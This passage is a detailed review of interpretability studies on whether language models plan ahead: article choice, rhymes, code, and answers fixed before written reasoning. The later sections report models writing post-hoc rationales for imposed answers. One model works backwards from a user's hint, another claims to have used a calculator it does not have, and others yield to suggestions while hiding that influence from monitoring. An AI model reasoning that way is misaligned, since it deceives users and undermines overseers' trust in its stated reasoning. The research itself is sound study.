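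Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with one to three billion parameters. Allomorphs are variant forms of the same word or ending, such as "a" and "an". The choice between these two depends on the sound of the next word, not its spelling, so we write "an hour" but "a university". Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model starts from, using only words whose spelling and sound agree. The classifier then got nearly all the exceptions right, including all 41 for the Llama model. When they removed the direction it had found, a new classifier did no better than chance.

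They then made up 500 embeddings that resembled those of ordinary words, varying only their position along this direction. They put each made-up word in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and had the models translate it into English. The models almost always wrote "a" before words at the consonant end and mostly wrote "an" before words at the vowel end. The models cannhave memorized phrases containing made-up words, so they must have learned something more general. But each word was already in the prompt, so the test does not show that models anticipate words they have not been given.

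### Forecasting the word after the article

Kim and Lee used the *Future Lens* method. With pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, they trained a linear map from the hidden state where a model chooses the article to the one where it predicts the next word. At the best layers, the next word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. Accuracy was much lower at randomly chosen positions. In Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the next word was in the top five 82% of the time for articles and 45% for random positions.

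These figures come from predictable passages, as in *Future Lens*, but Kim and Lee filtered the random positions in the same way, so predictability alone is unlikely to explain the gap. We would expect this gap from the summed-probability argument, because representing the word after next is especially useful when a model is about to choose an article.

To test whether the models use this forecast, Kim and Lee took the direction that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds and used the map in reverse to find the corresponding direction in the earlier hidden state. They then moved the hidden state along that direction to the average value for the opposite article. In the best layers, this changed the article in 84% to 90% of cases, and in the 70B model in 86%.

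Kim and Lee conclude that the models choose the article from the sound of the forecast word. They may be right, but in the late layers, where the intervention works, the hidden state may already contain the choice of article. Because that choice strongly indicates whether the next word begins with a vowel, the map may have learned to infer the sound from the article. Reversing the map would then give the direction for "an", and moving the hidden state along it would change the article whether or not the model used a forecast. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their probe does not identify the exact computation. Hanna and Ameisen's evidence is less open to this objection because they selected features by their connection to the noun, not to the article.

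Kim and Lee also tested whether the models could report the sound that governs their choice, by asking them whether a made-up noun begins with a vowel sound, using the same embeddings as before. Moving the embedding along the sound direction reliably changed the article but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the yes-or-no answers. At least in these small models, information that controls the choice of article does not necessarily control the model's answers about the same word.

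### Intervening before the answer begins

All these interventions act at or just before the article. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, while the model was still reading a question. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with paired answers, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". For each pair, they took the difference between the average hidden states for the two nouns and steered the model along it at a single token near the end of a new question.

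Steering towards a noun made it a more frequent answer and shifted the article to match in all 23 models. But when a question strongly suggested the other noun, the new noun appeared much less often than it did on questions that suggested it. Maar and colleagues think the plan is spread over several positions and layers. The two nouns in each pair also always take different articles, so the steering direction may contain "a" or "an" as well as the noun, and could change the article independently of the noun.

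Maar and colleagues addressed a similar worry with an is/are test on Gemma3 27B. One question stated that there were 7 keys and that 4 were lost, then asked how many were left. The correct answer is "are 3", but steering at the question mark made the model answer with "is" in 93% of cases and with "1" in 58%. When the researchers simply wrote "is" into the answer themselves, the model never continued with "1". The steering must therefore have affected the number by some route other than the verb, which suggests that it altered a representation of the answer.

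The keys question was unusually favourable. Across all test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time. Steering in the other direction changed "is" to "are" in about half of cases but never changed the number from 1 to 3. The verb can evidently change without the number, so steering may have altered the two separately even in the keys question.

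## Whether models choose a rhyme before writing the line

A model has to look only one word ahead to choose between "a" and "an". A rhyme comes at the end of a line, often six to eight words away, and the line also has to make sense. The model could improvise the line and look for a rhyme only just before the end, or it could choose a rhyming word first and write the line to lead up to it.

### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

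*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. The researchers supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at every step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and features for meaning combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

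Their main tool was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It resembles the transcoders Hanna and Ameisen used to study articles, except that a single feature can contribute to several layers. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which trace a word in the output back through the features that raised its score. The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Features for rhymes with "it" and "eet" were active at the word "it", and they activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The "rabbit" features then activated others, at the end of the second line, that directly raised the score of "rabbit".

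An attribution graph describes the transcoder's approximation of a model, so the researchers then altered the features in Claude itself. Suppressing the planned words or injecting new ones at the line break strongly changed the probabilities for the last word. They also tried the same intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" found in another poem. It changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break.

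The same features also influenced the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which usually respond just before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model called the man's hunger "a powerful habit", without the comparison. So the "rabbit" features helped produce both the last word and a line that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions, forward and backward planning, on this study.

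To see whether the result holds for other poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about boxes of books and "a reader's delight", for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "delight", so the model can't have produced this line just by storing the sound of the first line and finding a match at the end. One of the lines they list as a success ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

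The 70% measures how often Claude follows an artificial plan, not how often it plans its own poems. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. They could not tell whether the transcoder lacks features for some words or the model does not always plan. They also warn that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

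I think the carrot couplet is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but weak evidence about how often it or any other model does so. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because neither the model nor the transcoder is public. Most follow-up work has used open models, with the exception of some text readouts of Claude's rhyme plans in 2026.

### Changing the rhyme in open models

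The last word of the first line, the cue word, sets the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested whether altering a model's hidden state at the end of the first line changes the rhyme in the second. They chose ten families of rhyming words, such as "king" and "ring", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. As in their test with nouns, they calculated the difference between the average hidden states for two families. They added this difference at a single token at the end of a new first line to steer the model from one family to the other.

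Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They repeated the test on the same 23 models, a mix of base and assistant versions. Nearly all produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Only two fell well short, both small base models that seldom rhymed even without steering.

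Hanna and Ameisen did something similar with features in the Qwen-3 models. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, or about 80% if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page". The features they found at the end of the first line mostly represented sounds, often with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. They multiplied these features by −3 and added those from a different couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases.

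Both studies count this as forward planning, since something at the end of the first line determines a word much later. But an improvising model would show the same effect. Any model that rhymes has to get the sound from somewhere, and the cue word is the obvious source. If researchers alter the model's record of that sound, the model will rhyme with the altered sound, even if it uses the record only when it reaches the last word. To rule out improvisation, we need to know how the model chose the words between the cue and the rhyme.

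### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues measured this with a method they call regeneration. They took the second line of a couplet, deleted its last word, and gave it back to the same model without the first line. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every", from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". The model no longer has "brick" in its input, so if it still writes "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick", the second line itself must lead it to that rhyme.

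Words from a common rhyme family sometimes turn up by accident, so Maar and colleagues used the average frequency of the other families as a baseline. In all 23 models, the right family appeared more often than this baseline. Lines that a model wrote under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Larger models and assistant versions generally did better. The researchers conclude that steering affects the whole line leading up to the rhyme, and they call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

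There are two reasons for caution about that conclusion. First, a high regeneration rate may depend on only the last two or three words, so it doesn't show that the model had chosen a rhyme when it started the line. Second, subject matter could produce the same effect. A first line that ends in "night" will often be about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may end in "light" whether or not the model chose the rhyme in advance. Steering reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the average of many lines ending in words like "night" may reflect their subjects as well as their sound.

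A separate measure does show effects early in the line. Maar and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without steering at every token. In one example from Gemma3 27B, the most likely word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all". The other probabilities hardly changed there and clearly diverged only later in the line. This early change shows that steering affected the word choice, but we can't tell whether "all" is a better way to begin a line ending in the new rhyme.

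Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model, when steered towards a new rhyme, builds the line to lead to it. They took two versions of each second line, the ordinary one and the one the model had written under steering, and deleted the last word of both. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme while it completed each version. If the model had built the steered line for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that line than when completing the ordinary one, but it did so about equally often for both.

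They also had the model complete the steered lines without steering. It returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so most of these lines could still fit the rhyme it had been steered away from. The rate for ordinary lines was close to 100%, but the researchers had selected couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully, which inflates this figure and weakens the evidence that ordinary lines suit the original rhyme better. They conclude that Qwen-3 models plan couplets forward but show no strong backward planning, although the results for the 8B and 14B models lean slightly toward it.

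The steering did change the words in between, but not in a way that clearly suited the new rhyme. The two studies also differ in that regeneration compares a line with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen compare it with a line the model wrote for another rhyme. A line that could end in either rhyme might pass the first test and fail the second. But Hanna and Ameisen's test may be too insensitive, because the model completes both lines while they push it towards the new rhyme, and a strong push could hide a modest difference between the lines.

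Their attribution graphs support the negative result. In the larger Qwen-3 models, the second line begins with little sign of planning. As the end approaches, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme's sound forward. In a couplet whose first line ends in "stayed", features for that sound carried over and eventually led to "laid". This process begins before the last word is due, about halfway through the line in this example, but well after the line break, where the model in the "rabbit" example had already chosen its word.

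In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model had a feature for a specific word before reaching it, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models through 100 unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the steered word, and the larger ones sometimes built a phrase to fit it, such as "had a recurring dream". The effect depended heavily on steering strength. Hanna and Ameisen see these features as possible plans for a short phrase, which may become plans for longer stretches in larger models.

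The same 14B model reliably prepares for a noun when choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn each kind of planning separately, and sooner if it reduces the training loss more. Articles appear in almost every sentence, so learning to plan them would reduce the loss much more than learning to plan couplets.

### The cue word and the line break

The line break has no sound of its own, so if altering the hidden state there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. The cue word's hidden state, however, will contain that word's sound whether or not the model is planning a rhyme.

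Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model they tested by steering at the cue word. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui then compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest models, probes at the cue word and the line break did much better than probes at any later token in the second line. The advantage of probes at the line break over those at the first word of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1B parameters to 38 at 27B. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was indistinguishable from zero.

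To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched hidden states between pairs of poems that differ only in the cue word. In one pair the first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and in the other the last word was "fear". After a successful patch, the model completed the "fright" poem with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that rhymed with the other poem's cue word when they replaced the hidden states at every layer:

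| Model | Patch at the cue word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

A probe can therefore read information about the rhyme from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B at the line break, but the models hardly use the information stored there. They rely on the cue word instead. The high figures for the cue word are much less surprising, since replacing its hidden state at every layer is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt.

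In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer shows information about the rhyme moving from the cue word to the line break. Patches at the cue word work in the early layers and lose most of their effect around layer 30 of 62. Patches at the line break start to work around the same layer and peak at layer 33, where 63% of the lines take the other rhyme. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of poems, with rates between 40% and 90%, but steering gave the same pattern with many more lines.

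Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Three of them, when processing the line break, attend almost exclusively to the cue word. The researchers changed only the cue word's hidden state, recorded the five heads' output at the line break, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. The other rhyme then appeared in 57% of lines, nearly as often as when they replaced the entire hidden state. Patching other sets of heads, including random ones, had no effect, and neither did patching the MLPs at the line break.

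Ma and Rui call the line break in Gemma-3-27B a causally active planning site. There is good evidence that the model uses the information there, but the model may just have copied the sound of the cue word to that position. The attention heads mostly move information from the cue word, and the patches change which sound the next line ends on. Ma and Rui did not test whether the model has picked a particular word by the line break, or whether it writes the next line to suit one.

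Gemma3 27B can plan its rhyme from either the cue word or the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to one of them, the model still rhymed and planned well, although its lines led up to the rhyme best when it could use both. With both blocked, it could no longer rhyme well. In Gemma2 9B, they identified two attention heads that attend to both positions throughout the second line. Replacing the output of just these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. The heads affected the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line, much as in Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen-3.

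### The same experiments in small models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They ran their test for planning features on every prediction in that line, and no feature passed. The features for "habit" affected the output only when that word was due, and suppressing them did not change the earlier words. Features for the sound "et" and for compulsion (as in "had to grab" or "must") combined at the end of the line to produce "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

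Jacopin (2026) claims in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, reproduce the Claude result. These models rarely rhyme unprompted, so Jacopin gave them four-line poems that stop just before the final rhyme. One poem ends "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage". When Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and added one for "around", the probability of "around" rose from almost nothing to 46%. As in Claude, the intervention worked at only one position.

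That position was the last token of the prompt, where the model was about to write the rhyme. According to a July 2026 correction, this differs from the position used in Claude, which was the line break, and steering at the line break has no effect on the rhyme in these models. An intervention just before a word is due can change that word even in a model that has planned nothing.

A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tested this on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The last token was again where steering worked, although the effect was large enough to change the text in only two of seven setups. Randomly chosen features also tended to affect the output most there. The last token seems to be simply where any feature most directly influences the next word.

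But when a poem stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompts at the last line break, so the models had to write the whole fourth line, and steered them at that point. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word, "around", became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the third line. The injection changed the next word but had no lasting influence on the rhyme.

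In that setup, the intervention raised the number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme family from 21 to 38 out of 720. Many of those lines contained the injected word, "around", because the steering had put it there. Among lines without "around", the number ending in that rhyme family fell from 17 to zero. Jacopin chose this second count after seeing the results, but the original count gave no clear evidence of success either.

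These experiments might have missed a plan because of how Jacopin found the features. Lindsey and colleagues traced their features back from a word the model had written. Jacopin could not do this with the available transcoders and instead searched for features that directly raise the scores of rhyming words. Such features may be good at making a model say a word immediately but poor at representing one it will say later.

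To get around this, Jacopin patched the entire hidden state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, using poems that were identical up to the cue word in the third line. With every layer replaced, 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch. The difference is within chance, and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The two hidden states differed, so the line break contained some information about the cue word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same pattern in much larger Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

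Jacopin describes the outcome as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which seems right. It is not evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin takes to be at least a hundred times larger. Patches at the cue word might also have produced a different outcome, since other researchers have changed the rhyme by patching there, even in small models.

### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their criteria to short Python programs, which small models write better than poems. They took 60 tasks that the assistant version of Gemma-2-2B solves correctly. Of these, they could classify 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no clear rule for which tasks involved planning, and the model sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

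In one task, the program has to sort a list of pairs by the second value in each. Python counts from zero, so the correct code refers to position 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma that introduces this part of the code. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared. They think the model writes the comma so that it can then write the "1". This is plausible, but the task description mentions the second value, so the feature could also be a record of that description. Also, anything that makes the model close the bracket early will remove the "1".

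A second example is harder to accept as planning in the form they describe. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, using the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Suppressing features for "2" made the model replace the formula with a recursive method that fails. The earliest such feature was active at the word "find" in the task description. These tasks usually put "find" before the thing to be found. If this one did, the model had not yet read "tetrahedral" and could not have had a plan for this formula. The feature may still have influenced the program for some other reason.

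The tasks were few, but the base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks and only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for "2" and for a minus sign, which belongs to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that training as an assistant helps a model select among plans it can already form. This agrees with the stronger planning scores that Maar and colleagues found in assistant versions, although neither study shows which part of the training is responsible.

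### Why the verdicts differ

The published conclusions on couplets range from universal planning to none at all, but the experiments contradict each other less than their conclusions do:

| Study | Where changing the model's state changed the rhyme | Effect on the words in between |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Changed to suit the new word in the examples shown |
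| Maar and colleagues, 23 open models | Cue word in all; line break clearly in two sizes of Gemma | Led to the new rhyme more often than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 | End of the first line, in the larger models | Changed, but suited the new rhyme no better |
| Ma and Rui, three open families | Cue word in most; also line break in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Just before the last word | No change |
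| Jacopin, four small models | Just before the last word | First word replaced, with no effect on the rhyme |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' focus on different positions in the text. Maar and colleagues could call planning universal because they steered at the cue word, where steering worked in every model. Ma and Rui focused mainly on the line break. But both studies find that nearly all models depend on the cue word and that Gemma-3-27B shows a large effect at the line break.

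The position of the intervention probably also explains a negative result in Jacopin's first study. Six ordinary methods, including steering and patching, had failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and Jacopin first concluded that only features from a transcoder can reveal planning. The correction limits this claim to the methods tested. Jacopin had applied steering and patching at the last token of the prompt, whereas Maar and colleagues succeeded with simple steering at the cue word in models of similar size.

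Researchers also disagree, mostly implicitly, about whether remembering the cue word counts as planning. Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning requires only an earlier representation that encodes some property of the later word. "Wing" and "sing" share a rhyme sound, so a memory of the cue word "wing" qualifies if the model uses it to produce "sing". This definition is easy to test across many models, but the sound is already in the text, and remembering it doesn't involve choosing a word. Nainani and colleagues' "can't say" label for words already in the prompt would also suit such a sound.

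The carrot couplet is stronger evidence because "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme equally well with "grab it". Remembering that sound can't explain why the model would pick one over the other, and the line changed when the researchers suppressed one of them. The main results from the open models concern families of rhymes, so they can't show that a model chose a particular word within a family.

The evidence is even weaker if planning also requires that the words in between lead to the goal. Lindsey and colleagues have persuasive examples but no measure of how often the rest of the line adapts. Regeneration measures this for many models, with the weaknesses described above. The stricter comparison showed no clear effect in Qwen-3, but nobody has reported applying it to Claude or Gemma-3-27B, the models where the line break matters most.

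Model size does not explain all the differences. Planning tends to increase with size within a family, but Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Ma and Rui say they don't know why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models.

A more decisive experiment would use two poems whose cue words have the same sound but whose subjects favour different rhymes. Researchers could swap the hidden states at the line break and see whether the last word changes while its sound stays the same. They could then remove the first line and the last word, as in regeneration, and check whether the remaining text makes the new word more likely than the old one.

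## Answers settled before the written reasoning

Many current models are reasoning models, trained to write a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers usually take the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. But if the model had settled on the answer before it started writing, the chain of thought may only lead up to that answer, much as the middle of a planned couplet leads up to its rhyme.

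### Deciding whether to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a weather service, before it writes its reasoning. They gave requests from two benchmarks to two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The available tools could not serve some of these requests. To predict whether the model would call a tool, they trained linear probes on its hidden state just before the first word of reasoning.

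The probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a random request that led to a tool call above a random one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decision the probes read before the reasoning matched the one they read at the end in over 80% of cases.

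As with response length, some of this success may come from the prompts, since a probe could just be detecting that a weather tool suits a question about the weather. *Why2Speak* (2026) checked for this in a model that can choose not to act, by comparing probes with a classifier given only the text. The classifier scored 0.63, and probes applied up to three-quarters of the way through the reasoning scored about the same (0.64 to 0.68). The probes' score rose to 0.98 only at the end of the reasoning, when they could have been picking up the decision from the explanation the model had just written.

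Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. They report that this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, with 100 requests per figure, the rates were:

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
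| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to tool calls. The researchers computed the tool-call direction from the model's state before the reasoning, but they kept applying it while the model wrote. The flips therefore show that the direction can influence the action, not that the decision was settled before the reasoning began. On When2Call, steering induced only 29% of calls in Qwen3-4B with reasoning off, compared with 62% with reasoning on. Steering may well work partly by skewing the written reasoning, which the model then acts on.

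### Reasons that fit a changed answer

In one of these tests, a user asks the model to play "baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responds that it can't play music. With steering, its output includes the same problem, followed by the conclusion that the right action is to set the volume to 100.

Two other language models classified how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on the classification for 58 of the tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied on invented facts, settings or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Steering against a call more often produced hesitation. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model kept returning to the missing state name in its reasoning, then asked for more details instead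 of searching.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar behaviour in five small chat models answering yes-or-no questions. When steered towards the wrong answer to a question about sport, one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the models stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. Steering in random directions also flipped many answers, in some cases about half, as would happen if it simply damaged the model and left it guessing. Steering in the probe's direction always flipped more, by a wide margin in the two largest models. In a reasoning model, though, neither kind of steering had much effect.

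These experiments show that a model can write a plausible case for an answer that someone has imposed on it. They don't establish how often models do this in ordinary use.

### Working backwards from a user's hint

A user can impose an answer by suggesting one, without editing the model's hidden states. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't directly compute this cosine. They added to the prompt that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

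The attribution graph, which also revealed the planned rhyme, traced the 0.8 to the suggested answer. Features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 divided by 5, which raised the score of 0.8. Suppressing these features moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to arrive at the new one.

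They compared this with two other cases. When it had no hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it does not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude did compute it, and a wrong suggestion from the user did not change its final answer.

The hinted case meets the backward condition for planning, and more clearly than most of the couplets, because the model chose an intermediate step to suit a later result. But the goal was already in the prompt, so the model did not choose its own answer early. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they could not explain with their method why the model used the hint at all.

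Two papers provide some evidence from other models and questions. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) predicted from a model's hidden states, before it began reasoning, whether it would rationalise a hinted answer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often the open model Tulu gave in when a user suggested an answer, on questions it otherwise got right. At one stage of training, reasoning before answering cut this rate from 90% to 1% on arithmetic, but only from 96% to 65% on knowledge questions. The model can redo a sum and find that the user is wrong, but it has no such independent check when it reasons about a fact. The reasoning also hid the user's influence. Tulu or a similar model had given in on 109 knowledge answers, but a keyword search flagged only two of them, and neither referred to the suggestion.

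### Where the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in the reasoning at which a model's answer becomes stable. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete it. Let p(i) be the model's confidence in its forced answer after i sentences, measured as the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

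i* = the value of i for which p(i) − p(i−1) is largest

The rise in confidence was usually abrupt. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, solved competition mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The point at which the answer stabilised depended mainly on the model. Its average position in each of four problem sets ranged from 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Google's gemma-4-26B, and from 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Much of the text after that point hedges or rechecks, but confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its values with no reasoning and with all of it.

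To test whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left the earlier text intact and changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. So the content of the early reasoning matters, not just the extra computation it allows. The later text also has some effect, since changing half its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

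They also trained probes to detect the boundary while a model is writing, so that software can stop the reasoning there. This shortened the reasoning by up to 55% but lowered accuracy somewhat. The 55% reduction was for Gemma on the competition problems, where the probe fired too early on 16% of the solutions and missed the boundary on 25%. For gpt-oss-20b on the same problems, stopping at the first detection cut 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy, while waiting for five detections in a row cut 26% and kept 98%.

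Scalena and colleagues excluded every case in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so in the remaining cases the right answer emerged only during the reasoning. The results therefore don't show that models decide first and reason afterwards. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often had a different answer, with some confidence, and later dropped it. Solutions with these dropped guesses were more than twice as long as the others.

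Forcing an answer also shows only the answer the model would give if interrupted. A person stopped halfway through checking a sum could give the right total, but finishing the check would still be worthwhile because it might reveal an error. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the later text may have uses their method doesn't measure.

### Early leanings and upcoming words

A model can also lean towards an answer early and then abandon it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Over 210 runs with various instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Letting it reason first barely helped, although nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with reasoning.

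Jo then examined 22 of these runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of the 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% for hidden states from unrelated prompts. It answered "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive". Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it.

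This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model, one question and one layer, and the oracle was sensitive to how questions were worded. In a check on runs where the model had just written its recommendation to walk, the oracle answered correctly in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give. The main result could also have arisen because the oracle is itself a version of Qwen3-8B. If the hidden states convey the question, the oracle may be giving its own wrong answer, which would also explain why it answered "walk" in runs that ended in "drive".

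Cox and colleagues provide firmer evidence that a model's answer can change even when probes can predict it before the reasoning begins. In one task, models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history. Probes predicted their answers almost perfectly before any reasoning, and the reasoning barely improved the models' accuracy. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

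Probes inside the reasoning may also pick up the word the model is about to write rather than its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. In 97% of cases, one probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same hidden states, was right in 22% of cases, compared with 19% for chance.

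The probe could reliably identify the final answer only when the model was about to write it. It was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 86% of the time one token before. The pattern was different in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where a different probe recovered the final answer much better than it recovered the next option mentioned, often before the answer had appeared in the text. Han and colleagues could not establish whether the model, the task or the probe caused the difference.

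### Where the text does the work

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easy and hard questions in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Probes combined hidden states from the whole text so far to predict the final answer, while a separate language model read the same text and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet. On MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall, the probes were accurate from the start, long before the separate model could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the separate model both started near chance and improved together.

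In one MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident in the final answer from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. In another example, about a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, then changed its prediction at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3. Reconsiderations and sudden realisations were also less than half as common, per step, in responses where the probe had been confident throughout, so they are not just a habit of style.

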